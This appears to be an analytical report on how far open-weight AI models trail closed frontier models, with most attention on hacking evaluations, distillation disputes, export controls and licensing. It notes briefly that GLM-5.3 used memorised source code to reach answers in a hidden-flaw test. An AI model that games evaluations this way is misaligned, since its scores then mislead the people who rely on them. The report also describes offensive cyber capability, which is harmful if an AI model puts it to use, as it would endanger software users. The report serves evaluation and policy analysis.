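The joint assessment gives the two Chinese models' scores in the first row. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds the American average and reports that GLM-5.2 did not reach the last stage.

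K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had already done so, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If the true rate were 10%, someone who could keep trying would have about an even chance of succeeding within seven attempts. On a real network, defenders might notice the failed attempts, which the simulation does not account for.

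UK AISI and CAISI gave no lag in months for K3, but CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 can be used to estimate a rough minimum. In that report, GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, scored 41% on ExploitBench. K3, whose weights came out on 27 July, scored lower on the same test. The GPT-5.5 and K3 scores come from different evaluations and are not exactly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one and 24% in the other, but that difference is too small to change the order. The lag on this test was therefore more than three months, and its upper limit is not yet known.

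The assessment also had less evidence than usual because Moonshot AI's hosting arrangements restricted which tests the institutes could run. K3's overall hacking score is therefore based on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error.

K3 thus did well on general tests and poorly on exploits. One explanation, according to The Decoder, is that Moonshot AI may have trained K3 on answers from Claude, which would contain little about advanced hacking because Claude's filters block such requests.

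### GLM-5.3 and the estimates of autumn 2026

The wide gap in exploits soon narrowed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai wrote in *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, that it had kept the base model from GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from post-training, the training done after the base model is built. It also wrote that hacking ability had developed "faster than we expected" and claimed that the new model more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks.

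Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and reached a similar view. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that it could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. In *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, Kumari (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. Chance could easily produce that difference. Kumari also reports that, on an internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks on which both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had failed entirely.

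Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and Z.ai planned to publish the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, so on this measure the lag was four to five months. Anthropic sells a competing product and benefits if open-weight rivals seem dangerous. But Fasano and colleagues also cite a 17 September assessment in which CAISI called GLM-5.3 the open-weight model most capable of hacking, and Z.ai itself had made similar claims.

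GLM-5.3 lagged further behind the frontier on broader tests. Epoch AI had built a hacking version of its capabilities index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can construct exploits. In October 2026, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry found in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* that GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on this index and matched the closed frontier's score from six to seven months earlier.

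The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks that require a model to choose its own route and recover from mistakes. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, more than eight months before GLM-5.3's weights were due. According to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*, leading closed models had since completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests.

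Irregular also found that keeping test questions private does not always prevent a model from recognising them. It planted flaws in open-source software and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model used its memory of the original code, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes only to support a finding it had already made. Closed models did this too, so the problem may not change the lag much, but it makes every score on such a test harder to interpret.

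| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | simulated network | at least 7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | simulated network | just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | combined hacking tests | 4 months |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | complete exploits on ExploitBench | 4 to 5 months |
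| Barry and Lee | GLM-5.3 | index of about 15 tests | 6 to 7 months |

The shorter lags come from tests of a single skill, and the longer ones mostly from tests that require many steps in a row. This fits the software results, where V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 did well on short, familiar problems and badly on PortBench, which requires a whole working program.

It is much less clear that the lag is longer for hacking than for other abilities. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months for hacking is longer than its general estimate of four months for early 2026, but close to the six months that its stricter rule gives. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall but only four months behind in hacking. Open-weight models can lag just as far on a harmless skill. They trailed by about seven months on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

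As the frontier advances, a model that trails it by the same lag can also do more. In late October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. An attacker with that ability is a threat to Firefox's users even if closed models had it half a year earlier.

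These comparisons also don't measure how much of a model's ability the public can use. AISI and CAISI switched off the separate filters around the American models to measure their full strength, but the public versions have those filters on. Kimi K3 attempted every kind of attack the institutes asked for, and GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's exploit-building tasks. An open-weight model that matches a closed one from six months ago may therefore be more useful to someone with bad intentions than today's closed model.

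### No estimate for biology

There is much less evidence on biological weapons, although Pilz and colleagues suggested in 2023 that defence might be hardest in biology. None of the evaluations by AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI gives a lag for biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking results.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them, and in more detail, than American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models did. CAISI says the test "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy", so the results don't show whether the answers would help anyone.

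General science tests are the nearest substitute for tests of dangerous capabilities. On FrontierScience, which covers physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, against 79.5% for Opus 4.8 and 79.0% for GPT-5.5, each with a margin of error of about three points. On GPQA-Diamond, GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.8. These results suggest that open-weight models are close behind in textbook knowledge. But short-answer questions do not test whether a model can guide someone through laboratory work, and that ability could lag by more or less than any of the figures above.

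### Models that laboratories have not released

All the lags start from the day a closed model became available outside its developer, but the developer had the model earlier. Let *u* be the date on which an open-weight model reaches some level of ability, *t* the date on which the first closed model at that level was released, and *h* the date on which its developer first had it internally. Then

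*u* − *h* = (*u* − *t*) + (*t* − *h*).

The first term on the right is the public lag. The second term cannot be negative, because a company cannot release a model before building it. The true public lag is therefore a lower bound on the lag between the models anyone can download and those the leading laboratories hold, though estimates of the public lag can be too long or too short for the reasons already given.

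OpenAI spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it, and Llama 3.1 405B matched it about 16 months after release. Counting from when OpenAI first had a model of that level, the open-weight lag was at least 22 months.

Mythos Preview is a more recent case. Anthropic announced it but gave it only to selected defenders of important software. In CAISI's July tests it scored 57% on ExploitBench, while GPT-5.5, the best of the other closed models in the comparison, scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. An analyst who counted only generally available models would have put GLM-5.2 about 20 points behind the frontier on that test, but it was 36 points behind Mythos Preview.

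Open-weight developers have unreleased models too. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 at least two weeks before it planned to publish the weights, and Moonshot AI was selling access to K3 eleven days before it published them. Comparing the models that laboratories on each side hold would require subtracting these delays from the total lag. The known delays are days or weeks, whereas OpenAI held GPT-4 for months before releasing it.

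The extra lag helps outside defenders only if someone lets them use the unreleased model or tells them what it can do. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders in Anthropic's restricted programme found more than 10,000 flaws with Mythos Preview. Those defenders had between four and five months before the weights of GLM-5.3 were due. Defenders outside the programme did not have access to the model.

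## Why open-weight developers stayed close

Most open-weight developers have far less computing power than the companies they follow. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. Since early 2025 open-weight models have trailed by roughly four to nine months on Epoch AI's index, though the reasoning of Pilz and colleagues implies that a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget should trail by almost two years.

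Open-weight developers may have used computing power more efficiently, or trained on the outputs of closed models. A few well-funded companies may have shortened the lag by choosing to publish their models' weights. American limits on chip exports to China may have been too weak to hold Chinese developers back, or may be the reason any lag remains. Some of these causes could stop operating, which would widen the lag again.

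### Training with a tenth of the compute

Epoch AI estimates the training compute of some of the models in its index and labels each entry by how confident it is:

| Model | Released | Weights public | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | no | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | likely | 125.96 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | no | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | likely | 142.03 |
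| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | May 2025 | yes | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | confident | 142.19 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | no | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | speculative | 147.43 |
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | July 2025 | yes | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | likely | 145.81 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | yes | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | confident | 140.79 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | no | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | speculative | 150.00 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | no | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | speculative | 144.94 |
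| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | yes | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | likely | 146.46 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | yes | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | likely | 148.22 |

All five open-weight models were trained with between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on about an eleventh of the compute. It scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 on less than a third of GPT-4's compute, which shows how far training methods had improved in three years. The comparison with Grok 4 makes the open-weight models look better than they should, since Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was inefficient for its size.

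The compute gap and the observed lag do not fit the simple model from 2023. If efficiency doubles every six and a half months, a developer with an 11.4-fold compute disadvantage should need about 23 months to catch up. Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 after 256 days, or about 8.4 months. Efficiency would have risen by a factor of only about 2.5 in that time (2^(8.4/6.5)), so something else has to account for the remaining factor of four or five (11.4/2.5 ≈ 4.6).

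That number is uncertain. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and Epoch AI gives no estimate for Kimi K2.6, which may have taken more compute than K2.5. The doubling time is based partly on image classifiers. If language models have improved faster than it implies, there is less left to explain.

The table also counts only training runs that produced a finished model. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, and Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.ai do too. Headlines about cheap Chinese models tend to leave this out. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America called DeepSeek's $5.58 million training figure "misleading" because it excluded research, experiments and data. The American figures in these comparisons were often wrong too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train,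 not billions.

### More capability from each operation

The strongest open-weight models keep training costs low with a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 activates 16 of 896 experts, according to Moonshot AI. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, so inactive weights add almost nothing to the cost.

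The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* reports that the model has a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Epoch AI's estimate of 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore be enough to train it on about 22 trillion tokens, compared with 0.7 trillion if every weight were active. The real saving is smaller than this 31-fold difference suggests, because a model that uses 3% of its weights for each token is weaker than one of the same size that uses them all.

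The other large gain came from reinforcement learning on reasoning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps behind the correct attempts more likely. DeepSeek's version, GRPO, scores each attempt relative to the others at the same problem. If two of eight attempts are right, and each right answer gets 1 and each wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each result and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each correct attempt +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then strengthens or weakens the attempts in proportion to these scores. Nobody has to write out solutions, and the developer doesn't need a second model to predict how good each attempt will be.

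OpenAI had shown with o1-preview that training of this kind worked, and DeepSeek's R1 surpassed that model 130 days later. Epoch AI guesses that training the full o1 took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times its estimate for R1. The guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute for the extra training.

In January 2025 Amodei wrote that the field was at a "crossover point" where several companies could temporarily make good reasoning models, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as everyone spent more on them. On ECI the lag did lengthen after R1, but well-funded followers are still competing. Moonshot AI built Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same base model as K3 and added reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Moonshot reports that the new model scores 74.7% on ExploitBench, where UK AISI and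 CAISI had measured 32% for K3. The two results come from different testers, but most of a jump that large is probably real. K3.1 Pro remains well behind on some long tasks, scoring 31.5 on Program Bench against 65.0 for Claude Opus 5.5.

None of this explains the short lag by itself, because a more efficient method shortens the lag only if followers gain more from it than leaders do. Leading companies can also build mixtures of experts and use reinforcement learning. They can read DeepSeek's papers, and they have more chips to apply what they learn.

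Epoch AI also doubts that developers with less compute invent new methods faster. A shortage of chips pushes them towards risky ideas that save compute, but testing whether an idea works at full scale also takes compute. OpenAI and Google, which had plenty, produced most of the important advances. Higher pay also attracts researchers. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

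Copying other people's advances is a more promising explanation, because a company that knows something is possible can put its effort into achieving it. RoseTTAFold, a protein model from a small academic team, came close to AlphaFold 2 within seven months, before DeepMind had published its methods in detail. It scored 80.3% against AlphaFold 2's 90.2% on a common measure of accuracy, with about half the training compute by Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI also heard secondhand that Anthropic reproduced o1's approach in about two weeks.

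Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of release would have to train a model with it, which might take three months, while the leader kept improving. SemiAnalysis argues that the gap therefore moves in cycles. In each era (early scaling, then reasoning, then agents), a leading laboratory jumps ahead, and the others work out what it did and catch up. On this view, the lag should widen whenever a new method appears, and stay wide longer if the method needs more compute than followers have.

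### Distillation

Followers have one advantage that leaders mostly lack, which is a stronger model to learn from. In the original form of distillation, a small model learns from a large one's probabilities for the next word. Asked to complete "The capital of Australia is", the large model might give "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 7%, with the remainder spread over other words. Training then minimises

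loss = −Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*),

where *p* is the large model's probability for each word *w* and *q* is the small model's. Someone using a closed model through an API usually sees only the word it chose, so each answer carries less information. But a customer can collect millions of answers, and can ask for the reasoning that led to them.

Companies often distill their own large models into smaller ones. OpenAI makes its "mini" models this way, and Meta previewed its large Llama 4 Behemoth as a teacher for the smaller Llama 4 models, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds 'Multimodal' Models to Its Llama AI Stable*.

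DeepSeek tested how well it works across different sizes by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 worked answers from R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens. AIME and MATH are sets of competition problems and GPQA is a test of science knowledge:

| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
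| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A model trained on R1's answers, with a fifth of R1's active weights, retained most of R1's skill on MATH but scored about a third lower on GPQA. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues similarly found that imitation taught a narrow skill much better than general knowledge. R1's answers were more informative training data than the ChatGPT conversations used in 2023 because they included the reasoning steps.

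From this and a few weaker comparisons, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs severalfold across a broad range of abilities, and by far more on a single benchmark. It doubts that the broader reduction reaches tenfold. Some of the apparent gain may come from fitting particular tests, and a developer still has to run its own reinforcement learning, since a model learns to handle new situations mostly from its own trial and error. The calculation above also left roughly a severalfold gap unexplained, but both numbers are too rough for the match to prove much.

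### The accusations against Chinese developers

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of secretly distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says the companies conducted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, violating Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation within a long argument over what separates fraud from normal industry practice.

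| Company | Exchanges alleged | Tokens, at 10,000 per exchange | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | reasoning; grading answers; avoiding censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 34 billion | tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion | coding and tool use |

The token counts use a rough figure from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. By that estimate, MiniMax collected more than thirty times as much text as DeepSeek used to distil R1, and Lambert thinks about that much text could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek's alleged total is smaller than its own R1 data set, but Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers. A grade of a few tokens can steer reinforcement learning on a much longer answer, so token counts understate what a company gained.

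Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, request metadata and, for DeepSeek, links to specific researchers. It watched MiniMax's campaign in progress and saw nearly half the traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. These claims are detailed, and Anthropic is in a good position to know who was using its service. It did not measure how much the three companies' models improved as a result, although it asserted that their progress depended "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic also had a commercial interest and was campaigning for tighter chip controls.

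The dispute grew when Kimi K3 appeared. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot AI had distilled Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, to develop K3. According to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, he described an internal platform that switched between means of access to avoid detection. A day earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that officials were finding watermarks of American models in Chinese ones and had raised the possibility of sanctions. Neither official published the evidence for these claims.

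Moonshot AI had already responded to the rumours on 21 July, when Huang Zhenxin, who heads its business with companies, told reporters that K3's performance came from the company's own architecture and that K3 was not a copy of an existing model. 聯合新聞網's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術* lists the three techniques he credited. The first is an optimiser, the procedure that decides how far to shift each weight, which he said gets the results of 40 trillion units of training data from 20 trillion. The second is a form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another. Its computation grows tenfold for a text ten times as long, compared with a hundredfold in the standard form. The third is a way of passing information between layers that he said makes running the model 25% more efficient. Moonshot later denied the White House's accusation too, according to Antena 3's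 *Ce este „Kimi K3”, noul model chinez de inteligență artificială*, which relays CNN's reporting.

Some outside evidence points towards distillation. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a statistical analysis in which Moonshot AI's model identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This is suggestive, but many of Claude's answers are on the web, and a model trained on web pages could pick up the habit by accident. The Decoder sees K3's weak results in mathematics and hacking as another possible sign.

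Other people in the field were unconvinced. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence. *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) noted that Fable and K3 came out too close together for Fable to be an obvious main source. Even Dean Ball, a critic of K3 who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, accepted that distillation could not account for the model's performance. He objected to open-weight models because they reduce the commercial return on frontier research.

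Claude Mythos Preview is a partial test of whether followers need a leading model's answers, because it had so few users that rivals could not easily collect them. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 still came close to it at building exploits. Z.ai could have learned from other closed models, though their filters block many requests for help with exploits. Keeping a model private would thus remove one source of help for followers, but it did not stop Z.ai from coming close in this case.

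Distillation probably shortened the lag, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much. Attitudes towards it also differ within the United States. Mark Zuckerberg defended it in August 2026 and complained that American laboratories face restrictions on training data that foreign ones do not.

### Who publishes, and why

The lag stays short only while a developer near the frontier publishes its weights, however efficient the followers are. One company's decision can change the lag by months, as Meta showed.

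Meta published the best-known open-weight models from 2023 to 2024. In July 2024 Zuckerberg argued that open models were easier to scrutinise and kept power out of a few hands. NZ Herald's *Meta releases open source AI model* gives the business reason. Meta had no large cloud service through which to sell AI, and it hoped other companies would build on its models, much as phone makers build on Google's Android. In a mid-2025 letter quoted in ProductGeeks' *Meta is getting personal..again*, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 without publishing its weights.

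Muse Spark scored 155.11 on ECI, and the first closed models to beat that score came out on 5 February. If Meta had published the weights on release day, the open-weight lag would have been about two months at that point, and 112 days instead of 191 on 28 May. On the central estimate of Muse Spark's score, Meta's change of policy accounts for more than two months of the lag in Epoch AI's data for that spring. The score is uncertain, and at the bottom of its confidence interval Muse Spark would only have matched Kimi K2.6, so publishing its weights would not have shortened the lag.

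Meta then changed course again. In August it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop, and Zuckerberg promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that Meta released them on 15 October, 190 days after the first Muse Spark went on sale. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) adds that Meta gave the model extra safety training for use outside Meta's own services, and that the company's strongest models, Muse Wonder, remain closed.

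Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024, but this has hardly affected the lag because its own open models or a rival's were about as good. Qwen3-Max scored slightly lower on ECI than the open Qwen3 model Alibaba had released two months earlier. If Alibaba had released the weights of Qwen 3.6 Plus on 31 March 2026, the model would have held the open-weight record for a week, until GLM-5.1 was released.

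OpenAI's return to open weights had little effect for the same reason. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s AI Models To Be Available On Amazon’s AWS For First Time* describes gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model as the company's first open-weight releases in more than five years, and quotes OpenAI as saying that techniques from o3 and other internal models informed their training. On ECI, gpt-oss-120b scored five points below the Qwen3 model Alibaba had published eleven days earlier, and nine points below GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later and kept closed.

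Since January 2026, Chinese developers, above all Moonshot AI, have mostly held the open-weight record on ECI. Huang says Moonshot has published its models since K2 and will continue. The company can still earn money while doing so. Its largest source of revenue is API sales, and Metro Libre reports that K3.1 Pro's licence requires any firm that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Publishing models also brings customers to companies that were little known abroad. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter. Epoch AI cautions that OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market, since most people who use Claude access it elsewhere.

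Amazon has a different reason to publish, because it sells the computing that open models run on. On 1 December it released Ergo, which customers can download or rent through its Bedrock service. Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* says Amazon built the model in about six months and is pitching it to firms that do not want an outside AI provider to see their prompts and code. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that Amazon intends to train larger models.

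Commercial reasons like these can change. Epoch AI gives the example of Baidu, which had been committed to closed models but published ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek as a motive. An open-weight developer that took the lead would be tempted to close its models, since it would have more to sell. But several companies now publish strong models, so losing one would matter less than when Meta was almost the only one. If Moonshot had kept K2.6 closed, the open-weight GLM-5.1 would have been only 1.7 points behind it.

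### Chips and export controls

Amodei (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China were working. Many people had concluded that they had failed when DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. Amodei thought DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older, at a lower cost, though not nearly as low as people claimed. He found this unsurprising because everyone was finding ways to do more with each chip. He thought the controls would matter for later systems, and expected that one smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars to build, most likely in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get the chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time.

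Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the same day, argued instead that scarcity had pushed Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently, so the controls might be speeding up the progress they were supposed to slow, while costing American firms sales.

The record since then is consistent with both. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI suspects that the gap in ability has held steady because the gap in total compute has too, though it has little data on companies' total compute. This supports Amodei's view that chips matter. It does not show that the controls caused the compute gap, because American companies also have more money. The steady lag also does not support the idea that the controls sped China up, since the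 lag should then have shrunk.

In the simple model, each doubling of the compute gap adds one doubling time to the lag, or six and a half months at the rates used above. Moonshot claims that K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as a model from a year earlier, which implies about nine months. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports Amazon's estimate that Ergo is 19.6 times as compute-efficient as Kimi K2's base model, which came out 17 months earlier. That implies about four months, but the estimate covers only computer code and relies on Amazon's own measurements. If American companies doubled their compute advantage and nothing else changed, the lag would therefore grow by roughly four to nine months, which might double it.

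The gap between American and Chinese AI could widen. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while Chinese companies have to rely on scarce imported chips and less advanced domestic ones. Tang Jie, who founded Z.ai, has said the gap may be widening. Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is much less sure about the years after that, when China may be making better chips of its own.

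Some companies also get round the controls. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, probably for training. If he is right, K3 is weaker evidence that clever engineering can overcome the controls and stronger evidence that companies evade them. Even so, Moonshot seems to have been short of chips. Two days after K3's launch, requests were close to the limit of its computing capacity, and it stopped accepting new subscribers. Once a model's weights are public, such a shortage limits a Chinese company's own service far more than it limits the model's spread.

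Anthropic maintains that distillation strengthens the case for controls, because extracting a model's abilities at scale requires advanced chips. This is doubtful for simple copying, since training a model with 40 billion active weights on all 130 billion tokens attributed to MiniMax would take about 3 × 10²² FLOP, under 1% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.2. Reinforcement learning needs far more compute, so the argument is stronger for that method.

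Another objection is that chip controls do nothing to stop the theft of models. One commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a forum discussion of the essay, expected that China and several other countries could almost immediately steal the first models of the kind Amodei described. But the commenter added that these countries might not have enough chips to run them at a competitive scale.

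Export controls also restrict only some open-weight developers. Amazon and Meta can buy as many chips as they can afford, and their models would still be available if tighter controls stopped Chinese companies from keeping up. In 2026, relying on those models would have meant waiting longer for the same capabilities, since Ergo trailed the best Chinese open-weight model by almost three months.

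## Licences and compute thresholds

Whether a licence or compute threshold applies to a developer depends mostly on how much compute the developer uses. With about a tenth of the leaders' compute, open-weight developers have come within months of them. A rule can therefore cover the leading companies as intended and still miss the open-weight models that match theirs half a year later.

The short lag weakens some kinds of rule more than others. A rule that keeps a dangerous model away from the public stops preventing misuse once people can download an equivalent. A rule that makes developers report what their models can do keeps much of its value, because the government can learn from the reports what open-weight models will probably be able to do next. Nearly all current American rules are of the reporting kind, but more because of politics and industry opposition than because of the short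 lag.

### What happened to the licensing proposal

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues suggested that developers of the riskiest models might need a licence before releasing a model, or even before training it. As protection against misuse, the idea needed a long lag. Suppose a review delays a closed model by *r* months, and open-weight developers would have matched the model *L* months after its original release date. If the review does not slow those developers down, the time between the two releases is

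*L* − *r*.

GPT-4 went unmatched for about 16 months, so a six-month licensing review before release would have left it a lead of about ten months. If the lag were six months, the same review would leave no lead, and the public would get the licensed model and an unlicensed equivalent at about the same time. The review would probably delay followers too, since they learn from released models and some may distil them. The government would have six months to study the model, but the company would lose most of the time in which it could charge for having the best one.

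The proposed licence would not have applied to the strong open-weight models of 2025 and early 2026. Anderljung and colleagues suggested exempting models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that these models used 4 to 6 × 10²⁴, about a twentieth of that. Anderljung and colleagues also proposed minimal requirements for publishing weights, starting at a tenth or a hundredth of the licensing threshold. A cutoff at a tenth would still have excluded these models, while one at a hundredth would have covered them if the regulator could have enforced it against their developers, who were mostly in China.

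The short lag weakens the case for licensing development less, because that case rested on the dangers of theft and of companies' internal use of unreleased models. These dangers arise inside the leading company, so a rival's release six months later does not reduce them.

Licensing also had problems unrelated to the lag. Toner and Fist summarised workshops that the research centres CNAS and Georgetown's CSET held in the summer of 2023 for supporters and sceptics of frontier regulation, with technical help from Microsoft and OpenAI staff. Helen Toner, who had co-written the *Foreign Affairs* article on China, was then on OpenAI's board. Toner and Fist listed training licences among the ideas that governments would struggle to carry out at the time, because nobody had settled on good practice for managing the risks, agencies lacked expertise, and a heavy burden might push developers to design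 systems that escaped the rules. They recommended starting with a registry in which developers would report their training compute, architecture, test results and safety practices, run by an agency that could later grow into a fuller regulator.

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate again. According to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate*, he said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", although he had proposed something close to it two years earlier.

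Open-weight competition explains only part of the change. Altman was concerned about speed, and argued that if rules kept American companies from building what people want, customers would choose a better product from a less constrained competitor. Neither Tech Brew's account nor *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.* (Goldman, 2025) reports him arguing that a licence would be pointless because people could download an equivalent model. He did tell Senator Ted Cruz that the American lead over China was "not a huge amount of time", which was easy to believe because DeepSeek had published R1 less than four months earlier. But he could have made the same argument if DeepSeek had kept R1 closed.

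The political setting had changed more. Tech Brew links the new tone to an administration opposed to regulation as well as to DeepSeek, and the hearing was about beating China. Even Brian Schatz, a Democrat, said nobody in the room was proposing European-style pre-approval. OpenAI had changed too. Goldman reports that nearly a fifth of its staff worked in sales, that half of those who had worked on long-term risks had left by the previous summer, and that the company was restructuring to raise more capital. Months of delay would have hurt it far more than in 2023.

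Altman explained his reversal by saying he had learned more about how the world works and grown more afraid of regulation going too far. He had already warned in 2023 that rules might let China overtake the United States, and had asked for licences anyway. Because the China argument was not new, politics and commercial interest probably account for most of the change. Open-weight competition mattered mainly because the most impressive Chinese competitor happened to publish its weights.

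The closest thing to a licence in American law is now New York's disclosure requirement for large frontier developers. Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, from 1 January 2027 they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, plus anything else the state office asks for, and the company must renew it every two years. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. This is registration, because the office does not have to judge whether the model is safe, and it requires less technical information than Toner and Fist had wanted. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary federal review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

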